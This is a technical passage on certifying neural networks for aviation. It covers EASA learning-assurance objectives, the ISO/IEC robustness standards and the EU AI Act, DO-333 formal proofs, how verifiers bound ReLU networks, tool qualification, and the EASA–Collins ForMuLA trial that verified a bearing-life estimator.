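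None of the four ISO/IEC properties concerns what happens when developers retrain a network on slightly different data. The standards do allow a company to compare networks by a stability criterion if the networks do the same task and the company uses the same domain and objective for each. Comparing the twenty retrained runway finders from the discussion of LM-11 this way would show whether each one resists noise, but not whether they agree with one another. All twenty could be perfectly stable and still put the same runway corner in different places.

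The ISO/IEC draft would require a company to test each disturbance separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. For example, six disturbances, such as noise, blur and glare, give 15 possible pairs. In LM-12, EASA asks for anticipated disturbances but doesn't say how to combine them, so an applicant could use the ISO/IEC scheme there.

Under the draft, the company would also regularly collect representative data from operation and check the network against the thresholds it used before deployment. EASA's robustness objectives end earlier, with the inference model, and a separate continuous safety assessment covers operation. Performance in service could worsen for some time without causing a safety event, so rechecking the original thresholds may give an earlier warning.

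Neither EASA nor ISO/IEC is stricter about thresholds in every respect. EASA expects companies to set acceptable levels before training starts. ISO/IEC would let a company that starts without a threshold set one during development from a baseline measurement, which comes close to measuring the network and declaring the result acceptable. But the company would have to justify its choice in writing, and EASA's LM-02 does not require a justification as explicitly.

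### Do the aviation texts cite the series?

EASA writes in Issue 02 that it follows the progress of SC 42 and of JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Issue 02 does not list the 24029 series among its references. It takes a definition of feature engineering, the preparation of raw data for a model, from another ISO/IEC report on AI, so EASA does not exclude ISO sources in general. It is not publicly known whether the ED-324 draft cites the series.

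The links are closer at the European level. JTC 21 collaborated with SC 42 on Part 2, and the European bodies adopted Part 1, ISO/IEC (2021), as their own technical report in 2023. Robustness experts from the French company Numalis also worked with EASA on MLEAP, according to EASA's partner. These links do not make the ISO/IEC series a recognised means of compliance in aviation.

### Harmonised standards and the AI Act

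Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and providers must protect them against attacks such as adversarial examples. Article 15 contains no formula or numerical limit, so companies need standards to turn its requirements into tests.

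Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, if a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A standard is harmonised only if a European standards body adopts it at the European Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. JTC 21 is responsible for the standards under the Act. Adopting an ISO/IEC document in Europe does not by itself create the presumption, and a technical report such as Part 1 sets no requirements that a company could meet.

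The presumption does not carry over to aircraft approval, so an applicant cannot obtain an approval by showing conformity with a harmonised AI standard. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, Regulation 2018/1139. Under the amendment, the Commission must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act when it adopts rules on AI safety components in fields such as airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. That section includes Article 15 but not Article 40. Under Article 2(2), most of the Act, including Article 40, does not apply to high-risk systems in products covered by the aviation regulation.

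The phrase "take into account" also leaves the Commission and EASA some freedom in how they adapt Article 15. EASA told Halldale that its second proposal will tie the general framework to existing aviation regulations, as the AI Act requires.

A harmonised or ISO/IEC standard could still become useful if EASA named it in its acceptable means of compliance. The draft rules of 10 November 2025 include both acceptable means of compliance and detailed specifications, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Until EASA names such a standard, an applicant can propose Part 2 as a method for an individual project and justify its use.

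The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, postponing the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The postponement has little direct effect on aircraft, because those duties bind applicants only through aviation rules that EASA and the Commission have yet to finish.

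The Commission's original proposal for the amendment would also have extended the duty to take Section 2 into account to further parts of Regulation 2018/1139. That would make Article 15 relevant to more fields of aviation, but it would not give harmonised standards the effect they have under Article 40.

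## What credit can formal methods earn as certification evidence?

An applicant who offers EASA a proof about a neural network can cite a precedent, because aviation authorities have accepted proofs about conventional software for more than a decade. The rules are in DO-333 (ED-216 in Europe), a December 2011 supplement to DO-178C. EASA recognises it in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, and the FAA does so in *AC 20-115D*.

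### Proof under DO-333

Brown, Delseny and colleagues, who helped to draft the supplement, set out its conditions in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010). The applicant must write the property in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, for example as an inequality with a norm, two numbers and a set of inputs, rather than in words such as "the corners should be stable". The method must be sound, and the applicant must state and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver.

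Someone also has to check whether the formula guarantees at least what the original requirement specifies. For example, a valid proof covering changes of up to two grey levels doesn't show that the runway finder tolerates camera noise if the noise regularly exceeds that limit.

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that Airbus has used proof in place of some tests on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. An engineer writes a contract for a small piece of code, stating which inputs are permitted and what the code must return. A theorem prover then tries to show that the C code meets the contract for every permitted input. Because the proof is about C code and the aircraft runs machine code, Airbus also checks that the compiler has preserved the proved property.

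Dassault Aviation experimented with proofs of robustness in the DO-178C sense. Its engineers had to show that even abnormal inputs could not violate a few hundred internal assumptions in flight control software. They had previously relied on manual arguments because tests would have been costly and inconclusive. Automatic analysis proved about 85% of the assumptions, and theorem provers handled the rest.

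According to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, an applicant who uses proof still has to run the tests that show the software works on its target computer.

Proof also makes code coverage meaningless as a measure of completeness, so DO-333 has four other checks in its place. The applicant shows that:

- the proofs fully cover each requirement and rest on justified assumptions;
- the requirements specify an output for every input condition;
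- no output depends on an input it shouldn't depend on;
- no code lacks a requirement.

A learned function that reads images cannot pass the check on input conditions, because nobody can specify the right output for every image. Brown and colleagues write that an applicant who can't show that the requirements are complete must go back to structural coverage. But structural coverage reveals almost nothing about a network. So although an applicant can prove that the runway finder is stable, it can't use DO-333's reasoning to argue that little else needs checking.

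DO-333 applies directly to the ordinary code around the model. In objective IMP-05, EASA expects applicants to develop the inference model's software under the guidance that recognises DO-333. An applicant could use it to prove that the C code performs the network's multiplications and additions correctly. A claim that the network itself is stable falls under LM-12 or LM-13, where DO-333 applies only by analogy.

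### How a verifier proves a property of a network

Consider a tiny network whose input *x* is an aircraft's sideways position relative to the runway centreline, from −10 metres (left) to 10 metres (right). It has two internal units and one output:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

The function max(0, ·) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU). A unit is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it returns zero. The output *y* is the distance from the centreline on either side, so it never exceeds 10.

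#### Over-approximation

One family of methods calculates a set that contains every possible output, though it may also contain impossible ones. The general theory is abstract interpretation, and its simplest form is the interval bound propagation that the helicopter engineers used. Each unit lies between 0 and 10, so the sum lies between 0 and 20. This proves that *y* ≤ 25 for every position of the aircraft.

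The same calculation cannot prove that *y* ≤ 15, although this is true, because it allows both units to reach 10 at once when one of them is always zero. The tool would have to return "unknown".

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. Over this range a ReLU never rises above the straight line between its end points, so

*h*₁ ≤ (10 + *x*)/2 and *h*₂ ≤ (10 − *x*)/2.

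*x* cancels in the sum, leaving *y* ≤ 10, which proves the tighter property. The lines are still loose in the middle. At *x* = 0 they allow each unit a value of 5, but the network returns 0. In a deep network, this looseness can accumulate across layers until the tool fails to prove properties that hold.

#### Exact search

The other family looks for a violation, here a position with *y* > 15, and proves the property by showing that none exists. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, describe a common procedure:

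1. The verifier writes the network and the violation as linear equations and inequalities, leaving out the on/off behaviour of the ReLUs.
2. A linear programming solver looks for values that satisfy them all. If there are none, the property holds.
3. If the solver finds values that also obey the ReLUs, they are a real violation.
4. Otherwise the verifier picks a unit and splits the problem in two, one part with the unit active and one with it inactive, and repeats the search on each.

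If *h*₁ is active, then *x* ≥ 0, so *h*₂ is zero and *y* = *x* ≤ 10. If *h*₁ is inactive, then *x* ≤ 0, so *y* = −*x* ≤ 10. So *y* cannot reach 15 in either case.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) leaves the splitting to a general-purpose optimiser. Each ReLU gets a switch *z* that can only be 0 or 1. For *h*₁ the constraints are

*h*₁ ≥ 0, *h*₁ ≥ *x*, *h*₁ ≤ 10*z*, *h*₁ ≤ *x* + 10(1 − *z*).

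The constraints force *h*₁ = *x* if *z* = 1 and *h*₁ = 0 if *z* = 0. With a second binary variable for *h*₂, the optimiser finds that the maximum of *y* is 10.

Two units have at most four combinations of active and inactive, but 300 units have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so modern verifiers calculate bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose. In the example, splitting the range at *x* = 0 is enough for plain intervals to give *y* ≤ 10 on each half. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the best tools again combined linear bounds with such splitting.

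#### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true. It is complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time and memory. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, while exact search is, in theory, both sound and complete. A program that tried a million random positions and then reported that the property holds would be unsound.

DO-333 requires soundness but not completeness, because an unsound tool can produce false evidence for a dangerous network, whereas an incomplete one can leave an applicant without evidence for a good network. This suits current tools, since no method was both complete and scalable in a comparison on collision-avoidance networks mentioned in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026).

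Some tools now also offer weaker guarantees. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) added a probabilistic mode to their verifier for problems that sound analysis cannot handle. An applicant could present such a result as statistical evidence, but it wouldn't count as a formal proof under DO-333 that the property holds for every input, because a small chance remains that it does not.

### What EASA expects from formal methods

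EASA had tried formal methods in ForMuLA, a joint project with Collins Aerospace, before it wrote Issue 02. Under LM-13, EASA calls them promising but so far limited to "local evaluations". Under IMP-06, which covers preserving the model's properties during conversion, it writes that specific methods, such as formal methods, are "expected to be necessary".

Under LM-13, EASA suggests searching for adversarial inputs, for instance with MILP tools. This requires much less trust in the tool than a proof does. If the tool returns an altered image that supposedly shifts the network's estimate of a runway corner by 40 pixels, the applicant can check this by running the network on the image. If the search misses such an image, the applicant has one fewer test case, whereas a verification tool that misses one gives the applicant a false proof that none exist.

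A proof about small input changes fits best under LM-12, on model stability. EASA doesn't mention formal methods there, but its wording may still allow them. EASA uses "verification cases" under LM-12 and "test cases" under LM-13. Moy and Ledinot explain that DO-333 replaces "test cases" with "verification cases" in its coverage rules so that proofs can count. EASA doesn't say whether it chose the term for that reason.

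IMP-06 is probably worded more strongly because its property is much easier to write down. To specify the property in LM-13, someone first has to define mathematically what fog does to an image and which corner positions are acceptable in it. IMP-06 doesn't require knowing where the runway really is, because the trained model is itself the specification. The applicant can require that, for every permitted image, the converted runway finder places each corner within a tenth of a pixel of where the trained one does. IMP-06 is also the counterpart of Airbus's compiler check, which DO-333 already requires when a proof concerns source code.

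This property is easy to state but can be hard to prove, because the verifier has to analyse two networks at once and is limited to local evaluations for the same reasons as under LM-13. EASA's text is also inconsistent about the need for formal methods. Its introduction to this stage gives them as one option and "using the same test data set and obtaining the same results" as another. An applicant should therefore ask the agency early whether test results alone would satisfy IMP-06.

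### Which objectives a proof can address

Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* matches NASA's tools to the objectives in a draft of Issue 01. For requirements-based verification, Brat chose Prophecy, which infers rules of the form "if the input lies in this region, the output has this property" and then tries to prove them. For the network that judges runway length, one such rule might be that the answer is "yes" for every weight between 50 and 63.5 tonnes.

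For noisy inputs, Brat turned to SysAI, a statistical testing tool, and suggested Prophecy and formal methods for generating adversarial inputs. Statistical testing makes sense for random noise, where the applicant wants to know how often the output goes wrong rather than whether it ever could.

Proof can also help before a network exists. NASA's requirements tool FRET can check whether any system could satisfy a set of requirements, however its environment behaves. In principle, if the engineers had written the terrain into the requirements, this check would expose a contradiction like the one at the cliff edge, where a tight stability limit ruled out every accurate model. But FRET could not yet handle probabilistic requirements, such as a limit on the error rate.

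Brat lists methods for data, but none of them is a proof. One compares training examples with their nearest neighbours, which can reveal wrong labels. Another cuts video into blocks and discards the frames at the edges of the test blocks, so that nearly identical frames don't end up in both the training and test sets. No theorem can show that a collection of images represents future landings.

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) says that generalisation "can only be empirically determined". This is slightly too strong, because the generalisation bounds in LM-04 are theorems, but their crucial assumption, that the data match those in service, needs empirical support. The table below is an interpretation that extends NASA's assignments to the objectives in Issue 02.

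| Objective | What a proof can show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LM-10, requirements | A stated requirement holds throughout a region | That the requirements are right and complete |
| LM-12, model stability | Output changes stay within a limit on a stated set of inputs | That the limit fits the real noise and the set represents the ODD |
| LM-13, adverse conditions | A defined set contains no adversarial input | Behaviour in fog and other conditions that are hard to define exactly |
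| IMP-06, conversion | The two models agree within a tolerance on a stated set | That the trained model was right |
| LM-04 and LM-14, generalisation | How the bound follows from the sample size and confidence level | That the data match those in service |
| DM-08, data | Very little | Correct labels, representative data, a suitable ODD |

Agogino and colleagues leave open how much evidence is enough at each assurance level. The table doesn't specify an amount either, so a proof around ten stored images and a proof around ten thousand would both belong in the LM-12 row.

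### Qualifying the verifier

If an applicant relies on a tool's output without checking it, the tool needs approval for that use. DO-330 (ED-215 in Europe), the standard for this approval, has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. A verification tool can miss an error in the aircraft's software but, unlike a compiler, can't insert one. *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015) shows that a verification tool normally needs only TQL-5. It needs TQL-4 if the software is level A or B and the applicant also uses the results to justify leaving out other work.

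Because EASA won't yet accept learned functions above level C, a neural-network verifier would need TQL-5 at most. At that level, the applicant writes down what the tool has to do in the project and tests that it does, but needs no evidence of how the developers wrote it. For instance, the applicant could run the verifier on the centreline network with limits of 10.1 and 9.9 metres and confirm that it proves the first property and rejects the second. At TQL-4 and above, the tool has to meet essentially the same objectives as the flight software.

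DO-333 requires a sound *method*, for which peer-reviewed papers are typical evidence. Tool qualification covers whether the program implements the method correctly, and at TQL-5 it relies on the user's tests. Cofer points out that these requirements are less strict than many researchers expect.

The 2026 competition suggests that those tests need some care. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems in the main track and had one result marked incorrect. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, solved 2,637 and had 94 marked incorrect, and nnenum solved 1,378 and had 58. Some of these incorrect results are missing counterexamples rather than false proofs. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

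The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no results marked incorrect, although its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the program from their instructions. AI authorship would not be an obstacle to qualifying the tool at TQL-5.

Keeping a tool qualified may be harder than qualifying it once. AdaCore stresses that a tool is qualified only for a particular project. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a verifier for conventional software, warns that every release that changes the tool's capabilities may require a new qualification. This could make it difficult to keep research tools qualified when they change from one competition to the next.

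Pothon notes that DO-330 also mentions using dissimilar tools as an alternative to qualifying a single one. An applicant could run two verifiers and accept only the properties that both prove. However, the leading tools rely on similar bounding techniques, so the applicant would have to argue that the two verifiers don't share errors.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Another approach is to have the verifier write out its proof and let a much simpler program check it. In the centreline example, the proof consists of the split into active and inactive cases and a short argument for each. With *h*₁ active, the argument lists the facts *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂, *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0 and *x* ≤ 10, with a weight for each (here 1). Adding them up gives *y* ≤ 10, which contradicts *y* > 15. The checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the split covers every case. The check doesn't depend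 on how the verifier found the weights.

*Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* (Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues, 2017), a NASA-funded study, describes a simulated qualification of Kind 2, a verifier for conventional designs. It also considers qualifying only a proof checker instead of the whole tool. The checker is also a verification tool, so at level C it would need TQL-5 too. The advantage of qualifying only the checker is that it can stay the same while the verifier changes.

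The case for a checker is stronger for neural networks, because verifying a mature network verifier directly is close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). But separating the checker from the verifier isn't enough. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that the verifier Marabou has a built-in checker that uses the same kind of rounded arithmetic as Marabou itself. Other researchers have therefore written a checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a language that lets them prove properties of the checker itself. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes certificates made of exact fractions, so the checker doesn't have to round.

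The main drawback of these proofs is their size. Isac and colleagues removed unnecessary steps, which shortened proofs by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, though verification took 7% to 20% longer. Verifiers also have to switch off some of their optimisations to produce proofs, according to Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, proposes proving the property for a smaller network and proving that the smaller network's possible outputs include all those of the original. Ladner and colleagues name making proofs compulsory as a long-term goal for the competition, so the fastest tools don't yet have to supply them.

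A certificate also covers only the network and property given to the verifier. If an engineer exports the wrong version of the runway finder, the checker will accept a correct proof about the wrong network. *TorchLean* (2026) reduces this risk by defining a network once in the proof language Lean and using that definition to both run and verify it. The applicant still has to show that the aircraft's computer runs the same function.

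## What did EASA and Collins Aerospace verify in their joint trial?

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a neural network in a project called Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA). The network estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. They published their report in April 2023, when Issue 02 was still a draft. EASA says the demonstrations showed how formal methods and supporting statistics can help assess data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour.

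Collins supplied the use case and also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, wrote that one of the company's goals for the project was to propose formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance, validated by EASA, and so position Collins as a technology leader. It therefore matters which results outsiders can check and which depend on Collins's choices.

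### The bearing-life estimator

Remaining useful life is the time a component can keep running before it needs repair or replacement. An airline that knows a bearing's remaining useful life can replace the bearing when it is nearly worn out instead of at fixed intervals. In ForMuLA, the estimate supported maintenance on the ground. Collins has also suggested using such estimates to inform pilots in flight, which would need its own safety assessment because a crew can't inspect the bearing before acting on the estimate.

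Collins submitted the estimator as a benchmark to a yearly contest for verification tools, described in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). Collins said it wanted to give the tools' developers a realistic problem from future avionics. The benchmark contains three versions of the network, all trained on the same recordings of components degrading in flight.

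Each version reads a window of recent measurements from sensors that monitor the component. The window holds 400 to 800 numbers, depending on the version. For example, 20 readings at each of 20 moments would make 400. Estimators of this kind can also use data on the flight phase, the mission and the environment.

Convolutional layers apply the same small filters at successive moments, so they can detect a pattern such as rising vibration wherever it occurs in the window. Fully connected layers then combine the results into one number, the predicted life. The three versions have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters, and all their units are ReLUs. The runway finder from the earlier sections takes 262,144 pixels as input, over 300 times as many inputs as the largest of the three.

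### From requirements to formulas

*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) translates requirements for the estimator, such as stability and monotonicity, into mathematical properties. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) makes the trained networks, test data and example properties public. The competition version adds a third type, "if-then" properties. The formulas below express the published descriptions in symbols, where *f*(*x*) is the predicted life and *x*₀ is a window from the test data.

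#### Stability

If a few readings are somewhat wrong, the prediction should not change much:

for every *x* with |*x*ᵢ − *x*₀ᵢ| ≤ δ*r*ᵢ for the chosen readings and *x*ᵢ = *x*₀ᵢ for all others, |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)| ≤ ε.

Collins varied δ between 5% and 40% and the number of chosen readings between 2 and 16. The limit ε is in the property files. The competition's name for this property is robustness, while Kirov and colleagues call it stability and warn that control engineers use "stability" differently. It is unclear from the published description whether *r*ᵢ, the quantity the percentage is taken of, is the reading itself or the sensor's full range. For a reading of 10 on a scale from 0 to 100, a 5% change is 0.5 if *r*ᵢ is the reading and 5 if it is the range.

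Collins appears to have picked these numbers to test the tools, since Kirov and Rollini present the properties as a way to assess how well existing tools apply and scale. A sensor that is 40% off is faulty rather than noisy. Ordinary noise also affects every reading, whereas here at least 384 of the 400 stay as recorded. There are more than 10²⁸ ways to choose the 16 readings that change, and a proof for one choice doesn't cover the others. EASA wants disturbances that represent the ODD, so an applicant would have to measure the sensors' real errors. The resulting property would probably have a smaller δ and let every reading vary at once.

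#### Monotonicity

A condition indicator is a number calculated from sensor signals to show the state of a component. For an indicator that rises with wear, a natural requirement is that higher values should not lengthen the predicted life. If *s*ₜ is the amount added to the indicator at moment *t*, one way to write this is:

if 0 ≤ *s*₁ ≤ *s*₂ ≤ … ≤ *s*ₙ, then *f*(*x*₀ + *s*) ≤ *f*(*x*₀).

Collins considered shifts of between 5% and 20%. In mathematics, "monotone" usually describes how a function's output responds to its input. Kirov and colleagues instead apply the term to the sequence of an indicator's values within the window, so the shifts in this formula grow over time. An applicant who wrote only that a network "is monotone" could mean either.

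As with landing distance, a stable network can still make small errors in the dangerous direction. Here, it could predict a slightly longer life when vibration gets worse. Monotonicity rules out any such increase, although an applicant would have to allow a small margin for rounding.

The property is weaker when one side of the comparison is always a stored window, because predicted life can still rise with vibration between two other windows. Suppose the estimator predicts 300 hours for the stored window, 250 hours when vibration is 5% higher and 290 hours when it is 15% higher. The property holds because both predictions are below 300, but predicted life grows by 40 hours as vibration rises from 5% to 15% above the stored values. To rule this out, the applicant would have to compare every pair of windows in the region.

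The engineers also have to be sure that the requirement holds for real bearings. Vibration from a damaged bearing can drop for a while as the rolling elements smooth the edges of the damage. A later window can then have lower readings than an earlier one but less life left. If the requirement covered all pairs of windows, it could force the estimator to rank their remaining life in the wrong order and, as with the cliff edge, rule out an accurate model.

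#### If-then properties

An if-then property requires the prediction to be in an expected range whenever the inputs are in given ranges:

if *a*ᵢ ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ for every *i*, then *L* ≤ *f*(*x*) ≤ *U*.

For example, if vibration is close to its limit throughout the window, the predicted life must be under 50 hours, and if vibration is low throughout, the predicted life must be over 200 hours. A network that returned 100 hours for every window would pass the stability and monotonicity checks but fail both of these if-then properties. If-then properties also cover a whole region of inputs instead of the surroundings of a stored window. Collins provided several, with input ranges of different widths. A wider range makes a property more useful but harder to prove.

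### Running the proofs

A verifier needs the property as a set of inequalities. Ducoffe, whose slides on surrogate models refer to ForMuLA, combines the upper limit *u* and lower limit *l* on an output into one expression,

*g*(*z*) = max(*f*(*z*) − *u*, *l* − *f*(*z*)),

and asks whether its largest value over all permitted inputs *z* is at most zero. If the prediction for the stored window is 300 hours and ε is 10, then *u* = 310 and *l* = 290. An input with a prediction of 304 hours gives *g* = −6, which is allowed. One with 312 hours gives *g* = 2, which is a counterexample.

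The calculation is this simple because the stored window is fixed, which makes 300 a known number. Comparing every pair of windows would mean analysing two copies of the network at once. Ladner and colleagues write that the competition's original format for properties could not express properties that use one network more than once. Version 2.0 of the format, released in 2026, has a richer syntax meant to fix this. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity problems about collision-avoidance networks, written only in the new format, and four tools refuted all 50.

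Kirov and colleagues reduced global requirements to a set of local ones at points in the test data, wrote these as linear constraints and gave them to an existing verifier. They also developed a two-step method that combines abstract interpretation, which calculates guaranteed limits on the output, with simulations that search for violations. For example, if the calculated limits are 270 and 330 hours and the permitted ones are 290 and 310, the calculation alone cannot show whether the property holds. A simulated input that gives 315 hours would then prove the property false, but if the simulations find no violation, it remains undecided.

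EASA's summary of ForMuLA gives no count of proved and refuted properties, but in the 2026 competition, tools proved the property in 45 of the benchmark's 62 problems and refuted it in the other 17. Seven tools solved all 62, including nnenum, which ran without a graphics processor. The time limits totaled six hours, an average of just under six minutes per problem.

The other results show why it helps to combine proof with search, since CORA and SobolBox together could have settled the whole benchmark. CORA, which calculates guaranteed limits, proved all 45 true properties but found none of the counterexamples. SobolBox, which samples inputs and searches near the extreme outputs, found all 17 counterexamples but reported only one property as true, without a sound proof.

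The counterexamples show that the networks break some of the limits Collins set, but they don't show that the estimator is unsafe. If a prediction moves too far when 16 readings are 40% off, the right response may be to detect the faulty sensor rather than retrain the network, but if it moves too far when two readings are 5% off, the network probably needs work. For certification, each counterexample should therefore come with an assessment of whether its inputs could occur in service.

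### From stored windows to future flights

The weakest step in the argument is using local properties to stand in for the global requirement. Kirov and colleagues call these properties a "representative set", but they say in a note that a closer study of this step would need empirical evidence that it is feasible and mathematical bounds on the approximation. They leave both for future work.

If only 16 of 400 readings may vary, a future window falls inside a proved region only if its other 384 readings exactly match those of a stored window, which will almost never happen. Drawing conclusions about future flights from the proofs therefore requires statistics. For example, if an applicant picks 1,000 independent windows at random and proves that the estimator is stable around every one, the applicant can state with 95% confidence that it is unstable around fewer than 0.3% of windows from the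 same distribution.

Each of the 1,000 checks is a proof, which is stronger evidence than testing a few disturbances per window. But extending the result to new flights is a statistical estimate, and like any such estimate, it is weaker when the samples aren't independent. Successive windows from one bearing share most of their readings, and the 1,000 windows might come from only a few bearings. In that case, the number of independent bearings may matter more than the number of proofs.

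### The objectives and the stated limits

When EASA announced the report, it said the project covered the objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model. It also said the project had identified some formal methods as efficient means of compliance for objectives in the concept paper. EASA's summary and Cofer's outline describe what the project demonstrated, but matching those results to objectives in the final Issue 02, as done below, is an interpretation.

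| Demonstrated | Nearest objectives | What an applicant would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality, with statistical methods | DM-07, DM-08 | Evidence that the recordings represent future flights |
| Stability | LM-12 | Disturbances that match the real sensors |
| Robustness | LM-13 | Cases outside the ODD as well as near its edge |
| Monotonicity and intended behaviour | LM-10 | A justified and complete set of requirements |

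The robustness row depends on the definition of robustness. Cofer describes it as the response to inputs near the boundary of the ODD and compares it to robustness testing under DO-178C. LM-13 also includes adversarial and out-of-distribution cases.

The announcement mentions learning-algorithm stability, but EASA's list of achievements does not include it. A proof about one finished estimator can't show how slightly different training data would have changed the result. A verifier could compare two retrained estimators and prove that they agree within ten hours over some region. However, the applicant would still have only a sample of the networks that training might have produced, so LM-11 still depends mostly on experiments.

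EASA wrote that the ForMuLA report does not recommend particular methods or tools, and that the scalability and applicability of formal methods both need further development, especially for models with many inputs. An applicant therefore can't cite the report as proof that EASA accepts a given verifier, but it does show that EASA has already worked through this type of evidence with a company.

Collins only partly achieved its goal of having formal methods recognised. The final Issue 02 mentions them under LM-13 but not under LM-12, where the trial's stability proofs fit best. The LM-13 mention includes a caveat about local evaluations that also applies to Kirov and colleagues' method.

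### What carries over to other functions

Collins's involvement is a bigger problem for the choice of properties than for the calculations. The networks and properties are public, and seven tools reached the same answers on all 62 problems. The competition's organisers also check counterexamples by running the network on them. But Collins chose the disturbances, the monotonicity requirement and the expected ranges. Agreement between tools doesn't show that these are the properties a bearing estimator needs, or that the list is complete.

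The approach should transfer best to functions with numerical sensor inputs, where engineers know which way the output should move when an input changes. For instance, predicted landing distance should not fall as weight rises. The helicopter weight estimator is similar in size, with 350 inputs from a time window and one numerical output, although its memory makes tight limits harder to calculate. Monotonicity has no obvious equivalent for the pixels of a runway image, because a brighter pixel doesn't mean the runway is further to the left.

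The small size of the networks was a bigger limitation in 2023 than it is now. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Some properties allowed changes to a single pixel and others to every pixel. The properties were still local, so the result weakens EASA's concern about size but not about covering the ODD.

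A network's size is also a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The same tool left 77 of 200 properties undecided on two image networks with about 70,000 parameters each, close to the size of the smallest bearing estimator, though another tool reported all 200 as proved. Those networks use attention, which is harder to bound than ReLUs, and the benchmark's organisers had removed the easy cases. An applicant should therefore try a verifier on its own network before promising an authority any proofs.

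Collins has since added a much larger benchmark, a network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs, about the number of values in a 640 by 640 colour image. Four tools solved all six of its problems in 2026, but every answer was a counterexample, a single input that violates the property. These results therefore don't show that the tools could prove a true property of that network.

### After the trial

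EASA passed the results to MLEAP, whose partners were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis. According to EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome*, MLEAP chose three other use cases: speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones and visual inspection in maintenance. Speech and images involve the large inputs that ForMuLA had left for later. EASA used the first MLEAP findings in Issue 02 and planned to use the final ones in its rulemaking.

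Collins has remained involved through the work on ED-324/ARP6983, the subject of Kirov's 2026 keynote. But its own first steps towards approval have relied less on proof. In 2023, Cofer outlined two ways to start. For a level D function, the applicant would treat the software as a black box, test it against its requirements and perhaps add information about the ODD, the data and the basic architecture. For a simple network with a few well-defined sensor inputs, Cofer thought approval was possible even at level A, but only if the applicant completed full learning assurance and justified the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour. The applicant could do the latter with formal methods, conventional mathematics or extremely dense testing.

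The cruise-altitude network that Collins took to the FAA followed the level D route. EASA's present limits rule out the other route above level C. The case for formal proof is strongest for functions that are more critical than that network but still simple enough to analyse. So far, the bearing estimator has only demonstrated how such a case might look.

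## Can proofs cover the whole operating domain?

EASA wants stability verified over the whole ODD under LM-12, but under LM-13 it considers formal methods limited to local evaluations so far. This makes proofs hard to use as evidence of stability, because a proof around one stored input covers almost none of the inputs the network will meet in service.

How much of the operating domain can be covered by proofs depends mainly on the network's input. Researchers have covered entire domains, though simplified ones, for networks with a handful of numerical inputs. For networks that take camera images, proofs mostly cover only images close to individual examples.

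### How the combinations multiply

Suppose the runway finder's ODD has ten parameters and the testers divide each into five ranges. There are 45 ways to pick two parameters and 25 pairs of ranges for each, which makes 1,125 pairs. A few dozen well-chosen cases can satisfy the pairwise criterion for performance in LM-16, because each case covers 45 pairs. These cases may still miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as low sun, a wet runway and worn markings. The testers would need 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cases to include every combination of all ten parameters.

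Ten million proofs may be feasible. At one second each, they would take 113 days on a single processor, and many processors could share the work. But each proof would cover a fifth of each parameter's range, which is very wide for a verifier because its calculated limits get looser as the set of inputs grows. Dividing each parameter into 50 ranges instead would give about 10¹⁷ combinations, which would take more than 3,000 years to check at a million proofs per second.

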